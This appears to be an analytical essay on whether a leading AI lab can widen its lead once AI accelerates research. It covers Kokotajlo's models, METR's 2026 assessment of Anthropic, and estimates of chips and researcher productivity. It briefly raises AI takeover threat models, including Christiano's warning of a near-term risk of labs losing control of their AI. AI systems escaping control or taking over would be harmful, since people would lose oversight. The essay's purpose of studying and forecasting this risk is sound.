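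In 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the belief in big leads a delusion. He had earlier predicted that differences between AI systems would come less from the underlying models and more from safety restrictions and how much computing power each user could use on a problem. He reasoned that a lab gains little by building entirely different models for its staff and its customers. If he is right, an employee may get much more out of a model than a customer does, but a rival with a similar model can give its own employees the same advantage.

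"Delusion" is too strong a word if a big lead means most of a year, because GPT-4 was ahead of every other company's public models for nearly that long. But by October 2024, the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI* report had concluded that OpenAI's lead was mostly gone, as Fortune (2024) reported.

### Where the view allows for a lasting lead

Arbel and Tokson accept that some technologies leak slowly. A few countries and companies have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skill that is hard to write down. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, public access to models and staff changing jobs. This applies more to algorithms than to computing power, so a lab whose lead came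 mainly from owning more chips would be harder to copy.

So far, even a large advantage in chips has produced only a fairly short lead. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the American advantage over China in computing power at about ten to one, and the resulting lead in model capabilities at about seven months. Anthropic, which wants the United States to protect its advantage, also describes Chinese labs as "not far behind" on model intelligence. In June 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Chinese and Japanese models had closed in on the leaders faster than Western intelligence agencies had anticipated. If ten times the chips produce a lead of about seven months, an American lab would probably struggle to get years ahead of an American rival with a similar number of chips, unless its AI sped up its research.

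Arbel and Tokson concede that AI that improves itself could give its owner a durable lead if the gains grew exponentially, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. They conclude that competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves. That conclusion requires the leader to slow down, because a follower that sped up in the same way, but later, would stay the same number of months behind.

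Christiano's version also has exceptions. According to Astral Codex Ten, he allows that the US and Chinese governments, and perhaps the largest corporations, might be able to pull ahead of everyone else. He also doesn't find gradual progress reassuring. In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, he saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", as Zvi reported in *AI #194*. Several labs could lose control of their AI even if none of them had much of a lead.

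A lead that grew in calendar time over several generations of models would be strong evidence against the view that rivals keep up, provided that the rivals had similar numbers of chips and the comparison included everyone's unreleased models. Another six-month lead would not refute that view, since OpenAI has already lost a longer one. Public scores alone cannot show whether a lead is growing. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. The two labs could have been level, or one could have been far ahead and sold a model just good enough to match its competitor's. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know when each lab first had a given capability in-house.

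## Does a head start grow or shrink when research speeds up?

People disagree about whether a lab that speeds up its research a few months before its rival will pull away or whether the rival will keep up. A correction by Daniel Kokotajlo explains part of this disagreement. In 2019, years before *AI 2027*, he made a version of the argument that the first lab would pull away, but he later realised that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead.

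### Hoarded ideas

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) responds to the claim that a project could get far ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's model, several projects make discoveries and choose whether to publish each one or keep it secret. Each project can use its own secrets and all public discoveries.

Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones, and the runner-up has 50. The other projects together may hold far more than 100 secrets, but none can use another's secrets. The leader can therefore draw on 1,100 ideas and the runner-up on 1,050. If having more ideas makes a project faster at finding new ones, the leader adds to its secrets faster than the runner-up does, and its lead of 50 ideas grows.

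The lead lasts only if the research stays secret and somebody keeps paying for it. Kokotajlo thought both were realistic. Even if AI sped progress up to 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, he expected leaks and spying to become only a little more common, because people would still be running the companies. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. DeepMind had never made a profit at the time, and its parent company was covering losses of about a billion dollars a year. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

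### Two cars on a ramp

Commenters disputed Kokotajlo's claim that a lead could last, but as far as he could tell, none of them noticed the actual mistake. He explained it in early 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). His model showed a growing lead in ideas, but the rest of his argument needed a lead in years. When everyone finds ideas ten times as fast, a one-year lead requires ten times as many ideas.

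Suppose every project keeps all its ideas secret and doubles its stock of ideas each year. The leader starts with 200 ideas and the follower with 100. A year later they have 400 and 200, and a year after that 800 and 400. The lead has grown from 100 ideas to 400, but the follower still needs exactly one year to reach the leader's current stock. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

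The same is true if growth is faster than exponential. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) imagines countries whose growth rates rise with their own output, so that

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Take k = 0.1, with one country starting at 2 and another at 1. After four years the first has reached 10 and the second only about 1.7, so the larger economy has gone from twice the smaller one's size to six times. The smaller country reaches 2 after five years, however, and then repeats the larger one's path, always five years behind. No real economy could follow this curve for long, because the formula gives the larger country infinite output after five years. But it shows how a fixed lead in time can turn into a huge lead in size.

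In practice, projects don't keep all their ideas secret, so Kokotajlo considered a leader that finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research. He compared the public ideas to a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The wind speeds up both cars at the same moment, wherever they are, whereas without it the follower speeds up only when it reaches the part of the ramp where the leader did.

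Suppose two projects each gain ten ideas a month, nine of them public, and the leader is three months, or 30 ideas, ahead. Research then becomes ten times faster everywhere. Both projects now get 90 public ideas a month, and the follower finds ten of its own while the leader finds twelve. After a year, the leader's advantage has grown to 54 ideas, but the follower now gains 100 ideas a month and could make up that difference in about 16 days.

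Kokotajlo said that this nearly reversed his original conclusion. He now thought that, for a project producing only a small part of overall progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century. But the 90% figure was only an example, and the result depends heavily on it. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. A lab whose own AI did most of its research would likewise owe little of its speed to outside progress.

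### Three months ahead

In this example, progress is counted in months at the old pace. A leader starts three months ahead of a follower and, on the first day, gets a model that doubles its research speed, so it then makes two months of progress every month. METR estimated about the same speedup for Anthropic in autumn 2026.

If the follower never speeds up, after 12 months it has made 12 months of progress. The leader started three months ahead and has made 24 months of progress, so it is at 27, 15 months ahead of the follower. At the old pace, the follower would need 15 months to reach the leader's current position. The lead has grown fivefold by both measures, and it will keep growing.

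Now suppose the follower also doubles its speed when it reaches the level where the leader doubled its own. That happens after three months, when the leader is at nine months of progress and the follower is at three. The gap then stays at six months of progress because both now move at the same speed. The follower can make six months of progress in three, so in calendar time it is as far behind as it was at the start.

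If the follower takes six months to double its speed, perhaps because it needs extra time to turn its model into a useful researcher, the leader is at 15 months of progress by then and the follower is at six. The gap then stays at nine months of progress, which the follower needs 4.5 months to cover at its doubled speed. If both labs double their speed on the first day, as in Kokotajlo's wind analogy, the gap stays at three months of progress, and the follower needs only 1.5 months to cover it.

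| When the follower doubles its speed | Gap after 12 months, in months of progress | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|
| On the first day | 3 | 1.5 months |
| After 3 months | 6 | 3 months |
| After 6 months | 9 | 4.5 months |
| Never | 15 | 15 months |

More generally, let h be the head start in months, m the factor by which research speeds up, and T the number of months before the follower gets the same speed-up. Once both labs have it:

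progress lead = h + (m − 1)T

clock-time lead = h + (T − h)(m − 1) ÷ m

When T equals h, the clock-time lead stays at h, however large the speed-up. Each month by which T exceeds h lengthens the lead by (m − 1) ÷ m months, and each month by which T falls short of h shortens it by the same amount. That amount is half a month if research doubles in speed and nine-tenths of a month if it becomes ten times faster.

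Compounding, in which the speed-ups keep coming, widens the progress lead but does not by itself change the clock-time lead. If each lab doubles its speed again on reaching the same later levels, to four and then eight times the old pace, the progress lead grows to 12 and then 24 months while the clock-time lead stays at three months. *AI 2027* describes roughly this pattern. OpenBrain's American rivals stay about six months behind while the amount of progress in those six months multiplies.

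Published estimates of how far behind a developer is usually measure the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. In the example where the follower never speeds up, it reaches level 12 after 12 months, and the leader passed that level after 4.5 months. The measured lag is 7.5 months, but the follower needs 15 months to reach the leader's present level. The two figures match only when both labs progress at the same speed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, with an average gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A developer improving at 15 points a year would need more than six months to gain those 8 points.

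### What could hold a follower back

The clock-time lead grows only if the follower's speed-up comes late or is weaker than the leader's. A late speed-up lengthens the lead once, while a weaker one keeps lengthening it for as long as the follower remains slower. Suppose the leader works at double speed, and the follower reaches the leader's old level on time, after three months, but then works only 1.5 times as fast as before. The follower will reach the leader's one-year level seven months late and the leader's two-year level 11 months late.

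A shortage of chips could have this effect. A follower might have a model as good at research as the leader's but be able to run fewer copies of it and fewer experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five labs were using at the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

| Lab | Median estimate | 90% interval |
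|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much computing capacity as Anthropic and nearly three times as much as SpaceXAI. These totals include chips used to serve customers, which took up about half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025, so a lab with fewer chips could partly make up the difference by using a larger share of them for research. Differences of this size could slow a follower somewhat, but they don't look large enough to leave any of the top three labs far behind.

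The lead could also grow. Forethought suggests that the first company to automate AI research might buy most of the world's AI chips, either because its better demonstrations would attract more investment or because its better algorithms would let it do more with each chip. That would turn a brief lead in software into a longer lead in hardware. So far at least one lab, SpaceX, has moved in the other direction by renting some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

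*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a contest of this kind between two economic blocs. The parameter λ sets how a technology gap changes by itself. When λ is negative, copying closes the gap, with half of it disappearing in about five years at −0.14 a year, and when λ is positive, the gap grows faster as it widens. Sytsma got the highest value, 0.5, by assuming that only the leader has automated AI research, that this makes its software progress four times as fast, and that a quarter of the advantage survives copying. That value therefore depends heavily on the assumption that only the leader speeds up, as in the case of the follower who never speeds up.

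Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each with randomly chosen settings. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in about half of them, and λ was positive in 96% of those. In the other 82, the leader nearly always got that far ahead by spending its extra income on more hardware, and this usually took more than ten years. Buying hardware out of income therefore looks too slow to turn a lead of months into dominance by itself. The percentages are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew λ evenly from a range that is mostly positive. The model also measures the gap as a ratio, which can grow while the lead in clock time stays the same, as it does for Forethought's two countries.

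The follower might also lack a method. It can match the leader's old benchmark scores without having found the technique that sped up the leader's research. OpenAI's competitors were in a similar position until OpenAI released o1. A missing method usually delays a follower until it discovers the method or learns it from someone else.

### Leaks and purchased access

If everything the leader discovers leaks out six months later, the follower can never be more than six months behind in clock time, however fast the leader goes. On Kokotajlo's ramp, this means that after 12 months even a follower that never speeds up its own research has what the leader had at six months. It is at level 15 instead of 12, and its clock-time lag is six months instead of 15. But if the leader were working at four times the old pace, those six months would still amount to 24 months of progress at the old pace. A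 real leak would rarely pass on everything, so the follower could fall more than six months behind.

A lab that can buy the leader's model can use it to speed up its own research before it has built anything as good. In a simple case, the follower is three months behind and the model doubles research speed. If the leader starts selling the model one month after its own staff begin using it, the clock-time lead shrinks from three months to two. If the leader waits three months, it keeps its full lead because the follower has a comparable model of its own by then, so waiting eight months would gain nothing more over that rival.

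*Parker Whitfill's quick takes* suggests that a follower could even overtake the leader. If GPT-6 trains GPT-7 and GPT-7 trains GPT-8, a fast follower could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 without having paid for the earlier steps. But OpenAI could do the same, and could start before anyone else could buy GPT-8. The follower would move ahead only if it used the model better or spent its savings on more chips. People who replied expected labs to keep their best models for themselves and sell weaker or narrower ones, or to limit how much outsiders could use them.

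*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, accepts that releasing a model shrinks the leader's lead, because rivals can automate research with it or distil it. It adds that safeguards against using the model for frontier AI research might weaken this effect, and that Anthropic has begun to try them.

Anthropic's terms already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing products. In January 2026, engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost access to Claude through the coding tool Cursor. "We will take a hit on productivity," co-founder Tony Wu told staff in an email, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race*. Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's direct access in 2025. Wu's email is evidence that the leader's product was speeding up a rival's work, though he did not say by how much. He also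 expected the loss to push xAI to build its own coding models, which would make the delay temporary.

Anthropic went further when it released Claude Fable 5 in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the model silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. After researchers complained, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible but, as The Next Web (2026) pointed out, did not remove it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the model's system card, where Anthropic argues that a technical block avoids speeding up the developers most willing to break the terms. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives the company's broader reason as concern about faster AI development, and notes that critics suspect it simply doesn't want to help competitors.

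Anthropic's motive for restricting access doesn't change the effect on its lead. If its researchers have the speed-up and rivals can't buy it, the rivals have to wait until they build a comparable model or another company sells them one. The restriction can therefore preserve Anthropic's lead in calendar time, but it lengthens that lead only if rivals take longer than Anthropic did to get from the same level to the same speed-up.

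Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse rule, under which the lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. The leading lab could still make progress at its old pace, so Howard's claim that this would by definition stop the frontier from advancing is too strong. If the leader kept its old pace and a follower moved twice as fast, the follower would close a three-month gap in three months, and the rule would then apply to whichever lab moved ahead.

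### If ideas get harder to find

A commenter on Kokotajlo's review asked what would happen if the easy discoveries came first and later ones took more and more work. Kokotajlo believed this was true but doubted that it weakened the model much. In the example where both labs double their speed at the same level, the leader is six months of progress ahead. Suppose it then reaches a level where research gets so hard that it falls back to its old pace. Over the next three months, the leader makes three months of progress and the follower makes six, so the gap shrinks to three. The follower then reaches the same level and slows down too. The harder research undoes the growth in the progress lead but leaves the clock-time lead at three months.

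The comparison with identical cars assumes both labs find each idea equally hard. A follower often has it easier, because it knows that something works and has seen some of the results. In that case the clock-time lead shrinks, and the comparison overstates the leader's advantage.

The commenter also thought that each capability would have its own easy discoveries, so progress would come in bursts, with different labs ahead in different areas. Kokotajlo replied that such leads might average out if taking over the world required many capabilities, though he wasn't sure. Averaging matters less for a private lead in AI research, since a lab far ahead only in research could use that lead to improve its other capabilities.

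### If secrets are easier to keep than to discover

Another commenter argued that leaks and spying depend on people and so would not speed up as much as research, which would let a lab hoard many more ideas before any got out. Kokotajlo had thought the same in 2019. He still expected this effect to help the leader, but no longer knew whether it would outweigh the way leads automatically shrink as general progress speeds up.

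Kokotajlo returned to the question in 2025, in an exchange under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* with Davidson, who had written Forethought's analysis. Kokotajlo argued that if one country's progress became 100 times as fast, engineers elsewhere would still take about as long as before to study and copy its new products, which would be obsolete by the time they finished. Davidson asked why AI should speed up designing a technology more than copying it, since the copier starts with additional clues. Kokotajlo then realized they were imagining different situations. He agreed that copying might speed up almost as much as research if both countries had similar AI, but it would stay at human speed if only the leader had it.

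A follower six months behind would be somewhere in between. In the *AI 2027* story, which Kokotajlo used as a rough guide, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers when the leader's algorithmic progress is 100 times as fast as normal. Davidson accepted that such a follower might well copy too slowly to catch up before the leader's rapid progress faded. Both relied on the speeds in *AI 2027*, so their partial agreement is not separate evidence that a real follower would be too slow. They were also talking mainly about robots and other physical products, whereas a rival that stole an AI model could use it without reverse-engineering it.

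Kokotajlo also expected leaks to become rarer as AI took over from employees, because fewer people would know the secrets and the lab could stop its AIs from passing them on. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they accounted for only a small part of how technology spreads. He believed OpenAI had probably given away more by selling o1 and publishing results about it than it had lost to spies. If that is right, a lab's products would erode its lead much more than better security would protect it, unless the lab stopped selling them.

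## Is AI already speeding up the labs that build it?

The examples of a growing lead all started with a lab whose research speed suddenly doubled. Until November 2026, most of the public evidence that this happens at real labs came from the labs themselves. That month, METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic, using what it called unprecedented access to internal data.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

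METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic kept some sensitive topics out of the interviews and in a few cases refused to provide data.

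METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the project's staff shared this judgement, though they still disagreed among themselves. Before seeing the data, they had reason to doubt there would be much acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and progress has depended on ever more chips. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

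The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval depends on how METR set up the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the Anthropic-only figure would be the better guide.

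### Why released models understated the change

Shortly before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. The faster period was only a year old, and an estimate that left out the unreleased models lacked data for its last few months.

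The unreleased models also helped to distinguish a single jump from a lasting change of speed. Claude Mythos was much better than the models before it, and the unreleased models that followed kept improving faster than the old rate. With only the released models, one could argue that Anthropic had made one big leap with Mythos and then gone back to its old pace.

The leap may still explain part of the rise. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fitted well. dprkay's best guess was that Anthropic had been improving at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice the old pace. The chart has too few data points, and its error bars are too wide, to settle the question.

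Tests of released models may be becoming less useful for this purpose. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on METR's own tests, that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was still using more and more chips to train its models, but that growth had not sped up.

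METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 and stressed how uncertain this was. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, or about 1.7 times if the effects of the different causes multiply rather than add (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The AI Futures Project also got 1.7 from METR's estimate.

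Causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One may be hiring. According to dprkay, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher favored a different non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, but they did not determine how much AI contributed.

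Anthropic's earlier pace, the baseline for the speed-up, may also have been unusually slow. On METR's chart the recent trend is about 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. If Anthropic's normal pace had been 20, the recent trend would be a speed-up of only 1.45 times. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading labs, which is easier than advancing the frontier. METR lists a possibly slow baseline among the reasons its estimate could be too high, along with AECI's focus on tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI could improve quickly at those tasks and more slowly at deciding which research is worth doing.

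METR also gives reasons its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates had risen again recently, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

Outsiders can inspect the benchmark trend, but the 80% figure is close to an expert opinion, because they can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It adds that even full publication might not have produced agreement, since much of the hidden evidence could be read in several ways.

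### What employees report

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the figure staff had reported a few months earlier when using Claude Mythos 5.

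METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a more productive employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the question and how long people had spent answering it.

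There is good reason to distrust such answers. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The slowdown was partly due to inexperience with the tools, and AI has improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

### From eight times the code to faster research

Code output, at least, can be measured without relying on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. The company's code contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to work out what this increase meant for research.

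Eight times the code does not mean eight times the research, because researchers also think, read, talk and wait for experiments. Kwa begins with a standard economic formula:

U = M^β

Here M is the increase in code, β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the increase in each researcher's total output. Kwa takes β to be one half, which gives U = √8 ≈ 2.83. This assumes that AI helps only with code.

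The formula also assumes that coding can replace other research work to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the simple formula. Kwa tried other values, and the answer hardly changed:

| σ | Speed-up in coding, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
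| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 (easy to substitute) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will move their time to whatever is holding them up. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast, and the time this frees raises their output. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all day coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour explains the same eightfold increase. The overall gain in output is therefore nearly the same in both cases.

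The value of the code matters much more. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate is 2.3 to 2.7. AI also tends to use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although that figure was very imprecise. Dividing by it leaves 4.4 times the code and lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also be writing programs they would never have bothered with before, sometimes just for fun. Kwa settled on about 2.5.

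Others at METR disagreed. Nate Rush thought it plausible that AI had doubled a single researcher's output, but objected to giving one metric so much weight. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5 times as long, and about half of it has very little value, the real increase could be nearer 2.5 times than 8. Under Kwa's simple formula, researchers would then be only about 1.6 times as productive.

Neither number is the speed-up of AI progress, which also depends on chips. Greenblatt has suggested that progress might be roughly proportional to

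(researcher output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With the same chips, Kwa's productivity multiplier of 2.5 would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, and the one based on Rush's example would make it about 1.3 times as fast. For progress to be twice as fast, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive. If employees really were 12 times as productive, progress would be almost four times as fast, well above METR's estimate.

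Kwa's figure matches the share of the later speed-up that METR attributed to AI, but the match provides only modest support. The exponents are guesses, the code figures are from the spring while METR's estimate is for October, and METR's data included Anthropic's code counts.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so the company has repeatedly had to report how close AI is to doubling its pace. In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview put AI's effect "well short of" a sustained doubling of overall progress. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

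Anthropic's private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

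On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. The policy applies to a speed-up that the company either observes or expects. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR had gone further and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

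The difference is smaller than it sounds. In April, Anthropic was asking whether AI alone had doubled its pace. If AI accounts for 80% of a twofold acceleration, AI alone had still not quite doubled the pace by October, and the uncertainty in METR's estimate is far larger than the shortfall.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

No comparable outside estimate exists for any other lab. OpenAI has published a good deal about how its researchers use AI, but no figure for how much AI speeds up their progress.

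OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the running time of AI agents in eight-hour workdays. Before June 2026, the research organisation's agents ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of researchers were using more than $7,000 worth.

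Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, though the company's supply of chips had also grown a lot, so not all of the increase was due to AI. Attendance fell at some teams' sessions for helping colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they still did nearly all the high-level planning. OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

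Google DeepMind has released much less. With its Gemini Argon model, it published the lengths of the internal tasks that AI can complete. Naam estimates from this that Google DeepMind's AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. Naam's estimate for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long.

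These short times are a strong argument against the idea that AI is about to replace researchers, but a weaker one against METR's estimate, because staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant. An assistant that often needs correcting can still save a lot of time, especially if a researcher can run several at once.

OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily and may be getting a similar benefit, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's speed-up is lengthening its clock-time lead.

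### When a speed-up sustains itself

Whether a speed-up sustains itself or fades depends on how much research ability each improvement adds. Forethought's condition for a runaway process uses one number, r, which is how many times the capability of AI software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. Doubling capability here means that the same chips can do twice as much AI work, so a lab that uses AI for all its research also gets twice as many AI researchers.

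If r is exactly 1, the next doubling of the software requires twice as much research as the last one, but the lab has twice as many AI researchers to do it, so the doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last, even if the lab never buys another chip. If r is below 1, each one takes longer.

Forethought's central estimate for r was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The range matters more than the central figure, as the following calculation shows. It assumes that AI does all the research, that the number of chips stays fixed, and that the first doubling takes six months:

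| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 months | 17 months | 48 months | 136 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 3.6 | 6 months | 3.6 months | 2.2 months | 1.3 months |

At 1.2 the process sustains itself but accelerates gently, and a small error in the estimate would reverse that conclusion. At 3.6 a lab a few months ahead of a rival would gain an enormous lead in progress, even if it stayed the same number of months ahead.

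Critics reply that a shortage of chips would hold AI researchers back, because testing each new method requires training models with it. Past progress also overstates what extra researchers alone would achieve, because labs were adding chips as well as staff during the years used to estimate r.

In Greenblatt's formula, doubling research labour while the number of chips stays fixed raises total research input by only 0.55 of a doubling. An r measured against labour and chips together would then have to exceed about 1.8 (1 ÷ 0.55), instead of 1, for software progress to sustain itself.

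Even that formula may overestimate the speedup. It sets no limit on how much labour can speed up progress, so researchers who became 1,000 times as productive would make progress about 45 times as fast with the same chips. If every advance needs a certain number of large experiments, there is a limit, and the lab might reach it quickly. Kwa's calculation doesn't address this, because it concerns whether code can replace researchers' other work, not whether researchers can replace chips. Forethought replies to the critics that better researchers would choose their experiments more carefully, and that more efficient software would let them run more experiments on the same chips.

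An episode at OpenAI shows how valuable chips are to a lab's researchers. In August 2026, the company imposed security restrictions on work with its Astra model. Over the next week, the computing power that the affected research used for Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers had plenty of other work waiting, so they used the freed chips for other models, which made up about 85% of the drop. The episode does not show how much their progress would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing.

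Kwa estimates that computing power is currently growing about threefold a year. By Greenblatt's formula, that multiplies research input by about 1.6 each year, before counting any help from AI. So a lab that can keep buying chips can keep accelerating for some time, even if its software progress would not sustain itself on a fixed supply of them.

METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop Anthropic's acceleration and found no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or chips for experiments would seriously limit progress in the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence available against the critics, but METR was not confident in it, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis. The finding also covers only 12 months at a lab whose chip supply is still expanding,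 and it is weak evidence about what would happen if the number of AI researchers multiplied and the number of chips did not.

The runaway calculation also assumes that AI does all the research, and Anthropic has not reached that point. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions, including that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Until then, the tasks that only people can do will hold back the rest, and OpenAI expects those tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers'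 time.

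## How far ahead are the unreleased models?

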